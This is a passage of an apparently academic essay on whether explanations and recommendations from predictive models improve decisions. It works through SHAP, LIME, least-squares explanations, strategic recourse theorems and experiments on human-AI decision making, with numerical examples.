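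Informativeness, which Günther and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, isn't necessary for every decision maker. They prove that SHAP is uninformative about deep trees, but a user can subtract the SHAP contributions from the prediction to get the model's mean output, which is all that a separable payoff requires. The mean rules out no pattern of outputs on a finite sample, because the outputs elsewhere can make up the difference. Their definition of informativeness therefore suits a patient who wants to know about similar patients but is too strict for a policymaker who cares about the average.

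The distinction also works in favour of least squares when the model is nearly simple. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative about straight lines but become uninformative if the model can have tiny wiggles, because a tiny wiggle can have any slope. Such wiggles barely change a least-squares line. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the true model stays within ε of some straight line. The least-squares explanation differs from that line by the least-squares fit to the gap between the model and the line. This fit is itself a line, with a root-mean-square of at most ε, and no line on [0, 1] exceeds twice its root-mean-square. The explanation is therefore within 2ε of the straight line, and within 3ε of the true model, at every input.

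If ε is 0.01 and the explanation is the constant 0.5, every output is at least 0.47, so even a decision maker who fears the worst input has a guarantee. But the decision maker has to know ε, and they can't learn it from the explanation. Someone with access to the model has to compare it with the explanation across all inputs. This is easy with one input variable, but with twenty it can take an enormous number of queries without further knowledge of the model's structure.

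## Would a recommendation serve better than an explanation?

A decision maker who plans for the worst-case input learns nothing useful from an explanation unless theory rules out some models. Yang and colleagues suggest that an analyst with access to the true model could instead work out the best action and report that. The true model could be any of infinitely many functions, but the decision maker needs it only to choose among a finite number of actions.

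### Reporting an action

Yang and colleagues call a rule that does this a **recommender**. If the decision maker judges actions by the worst input, the recommender finds each action's lowest value of u(x, f(x), a) over all inputs and returns the action with the highest such value. A second version, for someone who considers several input distributions, uses each action's lowest average payoff across them. For someone who cares about the average over one known distribution, the recommender would return the action with the highest U(f, a).

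In each case, a person who follows the recommendation gets the same payoff as they would by understanding the model, whether or not that payoff is separable. For the policymaker who counts only people with x above 0.8, the recommendation would be "adopt" under the flat model of the training scheme and "decline" under the humped one, although both models have the same explanation, 0.5. Following a recommendation also takes no thought, whereas a cautious reader of an explanation has to consider every model consistent with it.

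A cautious decision maker has no reason to reject the recommendation. If the recommender returns action a, then a does at least as well as any other action under every model that would have led to this recommendation, so its lowest payoff across those models is at least as high as any other action's.

A recommendation may not be robustly useful even when following it gives the decision maker the full-information payoff. Suppose declining a programme pays 0 and adopting it could lose any amount. The recommendation "adopt" rules out the models under which adopting loses money, but adopting might still gain almost nothing, so the best guarantee remains 0. Regret shows the benefit better, because after hearing "adopt" the decision maker can avoid all regret by adopting but could give up any amount by declining.

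### Two users with different costs

Yang and colleagues point out that a recommender works only if its designer can build the decision maker's payoff into it. It may fail when several people with different preferences use the same information, or when the user knows something the designer doesn't.

For example, suppose a programme has a mean output of 0.5, and adopting it costs a city 0.3 and a rural county 0.6. The net payoff from adopting is then 0.2 for the city and −0.1 for the county. If the analyst recommends adoption because it is best for the city, and both follow the recommendation, the county loses 0.1. If the analyst recommends against adoption because that is best for the county, the city forgoes 0.2.

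The county can learn a little from the city's recommendation. "Adopt" shows that the mean output is at least 0.3, which isn't enough for the county to decide. If the recommendation had been "decline", the county would have known that the mean was at most 0.3 and that it should decline too.

The analyst could instead report each action's expected payoff, one number per action. The city would see 0.2 for adopting and 0 for declining. It would then know how much it can expect to gain by adopting, and that adopting is still right if the cost turns out to be 0.15 higher than expected. The county can use these figures only if it knows the city's cost of 0.3. It can then add that cost to 0.2 to recover the mean output of 0.5, subtract its own cost of 0.6, and decline because its expected payoff from adopting is -0.1.

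Reporting the mean output is simpler. The city, the county and anyone else whose payoff is the output minus a cost can use the same number, 0.5.

This works more generally if the users' payoffs are built from the same few functions. Suppose user i's payoff from action a is

uᵢ(x, y, a) = vᵢ(x, a) + s₁(x, y)·bᵢ₁(a) + … + sₘ(x, y)·bᵢₘ(a).

Every user can then compute the expected payoff of every action from the averages of the m basis functions s₁ to sₘ. Features of the output, such as y², are basis functions that don't involve the input. Reporting expected payoffs separately for N users and A actions takes N × A numbers, but reporting the averages takes only m, however many users there are.

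A least-squares explanation is also a report of this kind. Fitting a straight line is equivalent to calculating the averages of y and x·y. With inputs uniform on [0, 1], for instance, the line 0.1 + 0.8x contains the same information as the two averages 0.5 and 0.317. The line serves every decision maker whose payoff is linear in the output, with a weight that is a straight-line function of the input. This is the same criterion as for input-weighted payoffs.

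The slope of the line is useful when users know something about their own population. Suppose the analyst fitted this line to the whole country, and county officials know that high inputs are more common among their residents, with density 2x. The line then implies a mean output of 0.1 + 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.633 in the county, so adopting is worth 0.033 there. This figure is correct because the density ratio, 2x, is linear in x.

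| Report | Content | Who can choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for the city | Adopt | The city |
| City's expected payoffs | 0.2 and 0 | The city, even if its cost changes; others who know the city's cost |
| Mean output | 0.5 | Anyone whose payoff is output minus a cost, averaged over the national population |
| Averages of y and x·y (the line) | 0.5 and 0.317 | Also anyone whose weights or density ratio form a straight line |

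Computer scientists pursue the same aim for predictions made case by case. Gopalan and colleagues study "omnipredictors", which an analyst trains once, without knowing any user's loss function. Each user then applies their own rule to turn the prediction into an action suited to their losses, without needing more data. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* describes a single service that broadcasts predictions to users with different aims. Each user is guaranteed that, across the occasions when they chose a particular action, no other policy on a given list would have done more than slightly better on average.

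No list of averages helps users who worry about the worst input, at least when inputs are continuous. But knowing the model's lowest output would help all of them if their payoffs are the output minus a cost. If the lowest output is 0.4, the city can safely adopt the model and the county should decline. No linear explainer can provide this number, because the minimum of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the minimums.

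### Users who know something the analyst doesn't

Suppose the analyst doesn't know a user's cost and thinks it equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. The best single recommendation is to adopt, which gives an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. A user who knows their own cost and sees the mean output of 0.5 adopts only if the cost is 0.3, for an average payoff of 0.10. In this example, giving a recommendation instead of an explanation loses half the value of understanding the model.

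*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that shows a person a few facts about a case instead of telling them what to do. If the person has squared loss and is sophisticated, meaning that they draw the right conclusion from which facts the algorithm chose to show, any private information they have can only reduce their expected loss. So the best way to select facts for a sophisticated person with no private information also has the best worst-case guarantee over every kind of private information.

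Real users may overestimate what they know. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies American bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information. In that setting, replacing recommendations with richer information would help only if judges used it better than they use their discretion now.

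A recommendation can also influence people apart from the information it conveys. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, separately from the effect of the algorithm's predictions. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for making a particular decision. If so, an analyst who issues a recommendation alters the decision maker's payoff, which Yang and colleagues' recommender treats as fixed.

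### When people can change the input

So far the decision maker has chosen an action but could not change the inputs. A car insurance customer can change them, for example by buying a safer car or fitting a device that records their driving. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, ask which explanations are safe to give such a person.

Let x₀ be the customer's current input and f(x) the premium that the insurer's model sets at input x. The customer's payoff from moving to x is

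−f(x) − c(x),

where c(x) is the cost of the change. Staying put costs nothing and any other choice has a positive cost. The customer knows these costs but not the model, so they choose the x that looks best according to an explanation φ. Vo and colleagues call the response **non-harmful** if the customer's true payoff is at least as high as it would have been at x₀.

Suppose the explanation implies that a safer car would cut the premium by 10, and switching cars costs 6. The customer switches, expecting to gain 4. If the premium actually falls by only 4, they lose 2.

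The positive theorems are about a payoff averaged over a fixed distribution of inputs. The customer's payoff looks separable, because the premium and the cost add up, but the customer's action is the choice of an input, and only the model's outputs at that input and at x₀ matter. Writing this payoff as an average over the population would require a weight concentrated entirely on those two points, which isn't an intelligible model. By Yang and colleagues' Proposition 1, an explanation leaves the output at almost any single input undetermined.

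A least-squares line can mislead customers even though it gives the insurer's average premium exactly. Suppose the premium is x² and inputs are uniform on [0, 1], so the line is x − 1/6. One customer can move from 0.5 to 0.1 at a cost of 0.3, and another can move from 0.9 to 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. The line predicts a saving of 0.4 from either move, so customers who rely on it would make the first move but not the second. The actual savings are 0.24 and 0.56, so both customers would choose wrongly.

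| Customer | Cut on the line | True cut | Cost | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Moves | Loses 0.06 |
| From 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Stays | Misses a gain of 0.06 |

The line overstates one cut by 0.16 and understates the other by 0.16. The errors cancel when averaged, but both customers do worse than they could have.

### When an explanation can do harm

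**Theorem 3.2** of Vo and colleagues gives a condition that an explanation must meet if it is never to cause a harmful response, whatever the customer's costs. At every input x where the true premium is lower than it is now,

φ(x₀) − φ(x) ≤ f(x₀) − f(x).

In other words, the explanation must not overstate the cut. Vo and colleagues also prove that the explanation is safe if this inequality holds at all inputs, including those where the premium would rise. That is more than safety requires, because an explanation can understate a rise without tempting anyone. An explanation is safe exactly when the promised cut never exceeds the larger of the true cut and zero.

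This is enough because a customer moves only if the promised cut covers the cost of moving. That cost is positive, so the promised cut is positive too, which means the true cut is at least as large and also covers the cost. It is also necessary. If the promised cut at some input exceeds both the true cut and zero, a customer loses money by moving there when the cost of the move is below the promised cut but above both the true cut and zero. Such a customer will make the move if every other change is too expensive.

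LIME and similar methods aren't designed to meet the condition. Vo and colleagues give the example of a customer at x = 5 who pays a premium of x², or 25. The explanation is the tangent at that point, 10x − 25. Moving to x = 2 costs the customer 27. The tangent predicts a saving of 30, but the premium falls by only 21, so the customer loses 6. A tangent to a premium that curves upwards lies below it and so overstates every saving. If the premium curves downwards, the tangent lies above it and understates the savings, so customers who rely on it won't lose money but may miss worthwhile changes.

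SHAP values are even harder to act on. In another example by Vo and colleagues, the model is x₁ − x₂² and the customer has x₂ = 4, so raising x₂ lowers the premium. For this same customer and model, the SHAP value of x₂ is −3 if the feature is uniform on [2, 5] in the population and +12 if it is uniform on [2, 8].

Like robust usefulness, the no-harm standard depends on the worst case. Suppose the customer thinks that the true cut is equally likely to be 4 or 16, and so expects a cut of 10. If switching cars costs 6, the customer is equally likely to lose 2 or gain 10, which is a good bet for anyone who isn't very averse to risk. An explanation that leads to this belief still fails the standard, because it harms the customer when the cut is 4. Vo and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 to Bayesian customers and accept that the condition may be strict.

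### Recommendations that state the result

Vo and colleagues propose that the insurer recommend one change and state the resulting premium. The customer knows their current premium, so they can calculate the exact saving and compare it with the cost of the change. Vo and colleagues assume that the customer makes the change unless it would leave them worse off.

Such a recommendation never does harm. In the example above, the insurer would have to say that the safer car cuts the premium by 4. The customer would compare this with the cost of 6 and keep their current car. This holds however the insurer chose the recommendation, as long as the stated premium is true.

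Recommendations can also lead people to any set of non-harmful responses that explanations can (**Proposition 3.4**). In the proof, each person receives a recommendation to make the same change they made in response to the original explanation, along with the resulting premium. Since the change didn't harm them, they accept it.

This requires the insurer to know which change to recommend to each customer, but it sees only their features. Suppose three customers have the same features, the premium falls by 12 for each unit of change, and a change of d units costs them d², 2d² and 3d² respectively. The premium is linear in the change, so a linear explanation is exact. Given that explanation, the customers change by 6, 3 and 2 units and gain 36, 18 and 12, a total of 66. If they all receive the same recommendation, the best one is 3 units, and they gain 27, 18 and 9, a total of 54.

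Theorem 3.6 avoids this problem by assuming that people with the same features who receive the same explanation respond in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives recommendations based on features can produce the same responses as any other method that does no harm. An insurer who accepts the no-harm requirement therefore loses nothing by using only recommendations.

Vo and colleagues say that the assumption doesn't restrict how much people differ. It does allow for differences that don't affect their responses, but it is demanding because the theorem applies it to every explanation method. Across these methods, customers could be promised a cut of any size for a given change. So if two customers who take explanations literally always respond alike, they must have the same cost for that change. Otherwise, a promised cut between their two costs would lead only one of them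 to make the change.

Vo and colleagues suggest asking people about their preferences first, such as whether they would rather take a driving course or fit a recording device. The insurer could also offer several recommendations, each with its premium. In the example, a menu of 2, 3 and 6 units would restore the total gain of 66.

### Simulated customers

Vo and colleagues tested the no-harm guarantee on 100 simulated people with one feature each. The model was x⁴ − x² + 1, the features had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the penalty for changing a feature by d was between d² and 1.2d². Explanations based on a second-order Taylor expansion, which matches the model's slope and curvature at the person's input, led 49 per cent of people to reduce their own payoff. LIME explanations led 95 per cent to do so, while randomly generated recommendations harmed nobody.

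These percentages depend on the costs. Someone at x = 0.2 with a cost of 1.1d² responds to the Taylor explanation by moving to about 0.74. They expect to gain 0.10 but actually lose 0.11. If the cost were 2d², they would move only to 0.35 and gain 0.02. But the zero for recommendations was certain in advance, because the simulated people accept only changes that benefit them.

Two further simulations concern the firm's interests. Vo and colleagues trained the predictive model and the recommendations together, so that the firm guides people towards inputs where its predictions are accurate. They compared this with a standard policy that recommends changes using a fixed formula, which weighs a better prediction against the size of the change.

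| Test | Trained together | Fixed formula, three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, prediction error | 0.0002 | 0.007 to 0.01 |
| Insurance, share who follow | 100% | 100% |
| German credit data, F1 score | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| German credit data, share who follow | 84% | 100% |

The F1 score measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions and has a maximum of 1. The insurance data were synthetic. The credit test began with 1,000 real records, but the additional records and all the responses were simulated. In both tests the firm predicted better when it designed its recommendations to improve its predictions, although on the credit data fewer people found them worth following. The table does not show how much people gained.

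The method became unstable in a harder test, in which a hospital buys X-ray images from clinics and recommends what kind of image to submit. The training error jumped after each round of interaction, and the process didn't settle. Vo and colleagues leave such complex settings as an open problem.

### Who picks the recommendation

A recommendation that is not harmful can still be far from the best one. Suppose a driving course costs a customer 3 and cuts the premium by 4, while a recording device costs 2 and cuts it by 8. An insurer that wants to avoid losing 8 can recommend the course. The customer gains 1 and never learns that they could have gained 6. Recommending no change would also count as not harmful.

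*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) observes that these explanations highlight some features and withhold others. With a complex model, there can be thousands of changes that would reverse one decision, so somebody has to choose among them. Advertisers may even be able to pay to influence that choice, since *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes combining explanations with automated advertising to fund them.

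Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whose loan application is rejected mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully tell this person that they would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. It could also truthfully say that they would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. The applicant can act only on the second explanation, but it hides the main reason for the rejection, and with it a possible ground for a legal challenge. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim at understanding. Their objection doesn't contradict the theorems of Vo and colleagues, in which the person can only change their input or leave it unchanged, and can't contest the model.

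A recommendation protects people less than the formal result about it suggests. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that recommends an action without revealing its rule or what the action would achieve. The firm and the applicant start with the same beliefs about the rule. Before training the model, the firm publicly commits to a policy for making recommendations, and the applicant follows a recommendation only if doing so is worthwhile given that policy. The paper shows that neither side is worse off in expectation and that the firm can be much better off.

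An invented example shows what this guarantee leaves open. Paying off a debt costs an applicant 5. With probability 0.4, the bank's rule counts debt and paying it off brings a loan worth 10; otherwise, paying it off brings nothing. Without information, the applicant doesn't pay, because the expected benefit is 4. If the bank revealed the rule, the applicant would pay 40 per cent of the time and gain 2 on average.

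But the bank wants debts paid, so its best policy is to recommend payment whenever the rule counts debt and in two thirds of the cases where it doesn't. When the bank recommends payment, there is then an even chance that paying will help, which is just enough to make the recommendation worth following. The applicant pays 80 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average, which is no worse than having no information but worse than knowing the rule. Half of those who pay get nothing for it, and they would refuse if the bank had to state the result of each recommended action, as Vo and colleagues require.

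Even an honest recommendation can distract people from a better plan. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, aiming for success in as few semesters as possible. They could see the course timetable, but the algorithm that produced the explanations didn't take it into account.

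Some participants saw a counterfactual, which specified changes that would have led to acceptance. Others saw only a list of the features that had counted most against the student. Both groups got students accepted at about the same rate. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants with the counterfactual produced plans that took longer. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that of the plain list, but the plans still took longer under that kind of timetable. Participants nevertheless liked the plain list least in every experiment that included it.

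## Do explanations improve decisions made case by case?

The counsellors who planned courses for rejected internship applicants made a separate plan for each student. Doctors and lenders also decide case by case, often after seeing a model's prediction. The positive theorems of Yang and colleagues concern a single action for all inputs, so they don't apply to these decisions.

In this version of the earlier example, the decision maker can adopt the programme for some inputs and decline it for others. The programme still costs 0.3, the true model is still x², and inputs are still uniform on [0, 1].

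| What the decision maker believes | Adopts when x exceeds | Average payoff, case by case | Average payoff, one action for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1/3 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Least-squares line, x − 1/6 | 0.467 | 0.139 | 0.033 |
| Tangent at 0.5, x − 1/4 | 0.550 | 0.143 | 0 |
| True model, x² | 0.548 | 0.143 | 0.033 |

Although the payoff is separable, someone who trusts the least-squares line when deciding case by case does slightly worse than someone who knows the true model. Knowing the line's slope more than quadruples the payoff, though it added nothing when one action covered everyone. Someone who trusts the tangent makes the wrong choice for the whole population but does almost perfectly case by case, because the tangent is accurate near x = 0.548, where the right choice changes. Local explanations such as LIME's can therefore suit case-by-case decisions if they are accurate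 where the decision is close.

Someone who sees both the input and the model's output for each case needs none of these lines. They adopt whenever the output exceeds 0.3. They can also handle an input-weighted payoff, because they know x and so the weight w(x, a) is a known number for each action a. If the payoff is nonlinear in an uncertain output, they need to know more than the output's average, which is the problem decision calibration addresses. But if the outcome can only be yes or no, its probability is enough.

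### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman, studies what an explanation can add for someone who already sees the case. The decision maker chooses an action a and receives a payoff u(a, s) that also depends on the true state of the world s, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each possible state has a prior probability. Before choosing, the decision maker sees the features x, the prediction ŷ and an explanation z calculated from x and ŷ.

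The three researchers compare people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs. After seeing a signal v, this reasoner works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The average result is the **rational benchmark**:

R(v) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ].

No one who sees only the same signal can do better on average.

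**Proposition 1.** The benchmark is the same with the explanation as without it: R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

The explanation is a function of x and ŷ, so anyone who knows both could calculate it. Seeing it therefore changes neither the probability of any state nor the best action. The paper derives this from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal can't add information to it. The prediction is also a function of the model's inputs, so an ideal reasoner who sees all the inputs gains nothing from the prediction either. LIME draws random samples, so its explanations aren't strictly a function of the case, but this randomness is unrelated to the patient's disease and doesn't help predict it.

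The proof doesn't depend on the payoff. It would also work if the payoff depended on the input, with or without separability.

### A biopsy

In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone has a payoff of ε, a number between 0 and 1, either way. If the probability of disease is p, the expected payoff of a biopsy is also p, so the doctor should take one when p exceeds ε.

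Suppose that half of the patients have a shadow on their scan, and that 70 per cent of them have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The overall rate is then 40 per cent.

| ε | Best average payoff without the scan | With the scan | Value of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

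The scan has value only if it changes what the doctor does. Whatever the scan shows, every patient should have a biopsy at ε = 0.05, and no patient should at ε = 0.8.

Now suppose ε is 0.5 and we add a heatmap that highlights any shadow. An ideal reasoner already sees the shadows, so their payoff stays at 0.60. Without the heatmap, a doctor who can't read scans gets 0.50 by never taking a biopsy. If this doctor knows how often a highlighted shadow means disease, the heatmap raises their payoff to 0.60.

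Proposition 1 is therefore compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose decision maker can't understand the model and learns about it only from the explanation. In their setting, the model is the unknown state. Someone who already knows that the model is x² learns nothing more from the line x − 1/6, just as someone who can read the scan learns nothing more from the heatmap.

An appendix to the paper describes three ways real people fall short of the ideal. Misinformed people take in only a noisy version of the features. An explanation helps them if its connection with the state is easier to work out than the features' connection. Misoptimising people have the right beliefs but sometimes pick the wrong action, and an explanation can help them judge whether to rely on the prediction. Uninformed people don't know how the features or the predictions relate to the truth. A heatmap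 doesn't help them because they can't judge it. They would need an explanation that directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes measuring three quantities. The first, the **theoretic value**, is the benchmark with the features minus the best payoff from the prior alone. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart, so it is the same for every explanation. In the biopsy example it is 0.10.

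The **human-complementary value** is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. Suppose a doctor without the heatmap spots half of the shadows and biopsies only those patients. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctor's decisions would get 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

The **behavioural value** is the change in people's average payoff when they receive the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment. If the doctor spots four fifths of the shadows with the heatmap, the payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.58, so the behavioural value is 0.03. The other two values help to interpret this figure, since they put the largest possible gain from the heatmap at 0.05.

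The paper calculates the first two values for real chest X-rays. It sets ε = 0.5 and uses blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. The theoretic value is about 0.12, a quarter of the payoff from the prior alone. To stand in for human decisions, the paper applied a rule to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, so these decisions carried almost no useful information by themselves. An ideal reasoner who saw only the explanation, without the X-ray, would gain much less than 0.12. By this test, showing a similar patient was more informative than LIME or SHAP.

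These calculations require grouping similar cases. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who treated each one as a separate signal would appear to know every answer in the data.

### Hotel reviews and beer reviews

The three researchers also reanalysed two experiments on people. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw ten important words highlighted, some saw ten random words highlighted, and some saw two similar reviews. In the second, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive. The four kinds of explanation were highlights chosen by experts, highlights supporting the model's preferred answer, highlights supporting both answers, and a method that switched between highlighting for one answer and for both.

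| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Important words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotels | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotels | Random words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Books | Preferred answer | +0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Books | Switching | +0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
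| Beers | Preferred answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beers | Both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Beers | Switching | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beers | Experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The paper attributes the contrast to how well people could do unaided. Without explanations, participants were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, so they had a lot to gain. On books and beers, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what was in people's own judgements. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their method would have predicted the failure if applied in advance.

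The random highlights make that harder to accept. Ten random words reveal little about whether a review is deceptive, yet highlighting them raised accuracy by 0.07, which is most of the gain from highlighting the important words. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely or rely more on the model's prediction. Either way, an explanation with little information of its own can change decisions, so a low score on that measure doesn't show in advance that an explanation will fail to improve them.

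### A language model in place of people

The paper's last test is an audit. The researchers trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor sees a prompt and one model's response, and has to decide which model wrote it. The explanations list one to five "features", which are patterns that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's internal activity. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described the features in words and also made the auditor's decisions, so no people took part.

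One or two features made no difference to accuracy. Three features raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. For an ideal reasoner, three features already contained nearly all the useful information. The fourth and fifth therefore helped Qwen3-14B use information it already had, but it still fell well short of the benchmark.

Proposition 1 may not apply to this audit. It covers explanations that anyone could calculate from the prompt and the generated text. But a model's internal activity also depends on which of the two models is running, and that is what the auditor wants to find out. If the features come from the activity of the model under audit, they could help even an ideal reasoner.

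### What many experiments show together

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman) cites a meta-analysis as evidence that explanations do little for decisions. The meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman mistakenly call the results studies.) People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

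A lack of feedback may explain part of this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. The typical participant did 30 trials with no practice or feedback.

| AI gives explanations | Results | Team compared with the better of human and AI | 95% interval |
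|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. This pattern fits the account in which uninformed people can't use an explanation until they know how it relates to the truth. But the group with feedback is small, its interval includes zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomize it.

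Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Generative AI can also give explanations in fluent prose, which may work differently from highlighted words.

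Explanations in fluent prose can also mislead. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its reasoning than when it only makes a recommendation.

An explanation can also be designed to show people what they miss. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to show which features make a prediction informative beyond what people's own decisions already reflect. In an online experiment, adding this to an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced people's errors more than SHAP alone or no explanation. The targeted explainer for the regulator of credit scores is similar, but it addresses a conflict of interest instead of a gap in people's knowledge.

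### Lenders who would rather not know

These experiments all treat explanations as a way to help people get the right answer. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied people who might also care about whom the model penalised. Chan asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender that was making real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026).

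*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) sets out in advance the design of an experiment on loan decisions. Each participant considered two unemployed applicants and saw details such as income, race and gender. An AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Some always saw an explanation, some never did, and others could choose. One version of the explanation used SHAP to show only the financial reasons for the high risk, and another also included race and gender.

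Participants were more likely to override the AI when the explanation showed that it had penalised non-white or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. The increase remained after Chan controlled for how accurate participants thought the AI was, so participants don't seem to have overridden it only because they expected it to be wrong.

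Chan also varied the bonus. According to Altiorem, some participants received a fixed $0.50, and others a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the AI's prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that, overall, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores and only about 45 per cent the explanation. The effect of the bonus shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial, and almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender.

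An ideal reasoner refuses free information only if knowing it would itself make them worse off, because otherwise they could ignore it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the AI earns an expected bonus of 0.9 and overriding it earns 0.5. There is an even chance that the AI is biased, and following an AI that one knows to be biased causes guilt worth 0.6. A participant who doesn't look at the explanation follows the AI and gets 0.9. One who looks gets 0.9 if the AI is unbiased. If it is biased, they override it for 0.5, since following it would be worth only 0.3 after guilt. Looking therefore yields an average of 0.7, so this participant would refuse the explanation even though it is free. With a fixed bonus of 0.5, looking would not leave the participant worse off, because they could override a biased AI without losing money.

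Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51 per cent higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

### Undervaluing an explanation

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then found out, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

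This news should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose a correct prediction pays 1, and the label is equally likely to be due to the gap or to debts. Without the news, a participant expects a 90 per cent chance of default in either case and predicts default, so the explanation is worth nothing. With the news, they expect an 80 per cent chance of repayment if the gap was the reason, and a 90 per cent chance of default if debts were.

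| What the participant knows | Chance of a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.90 |
| Label and reason for the label | 0.90 |
| Label and news of the certificate | 0.55 |
| Label, news and reason | 0.85 |

With the news, the explanation is worth 0.30. (The chance of being right falls from 0.90 to 0.55 because the news reveals that the label may be a mistake, not because the participant knows less.)

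After the news, the amount real participants were willing to pay instead fell by 25.6 per cent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step. People may not ask for an explanation that would improve their decisions if they don't see that it would help them use what they know.

### Why these experiments don't test the theorems

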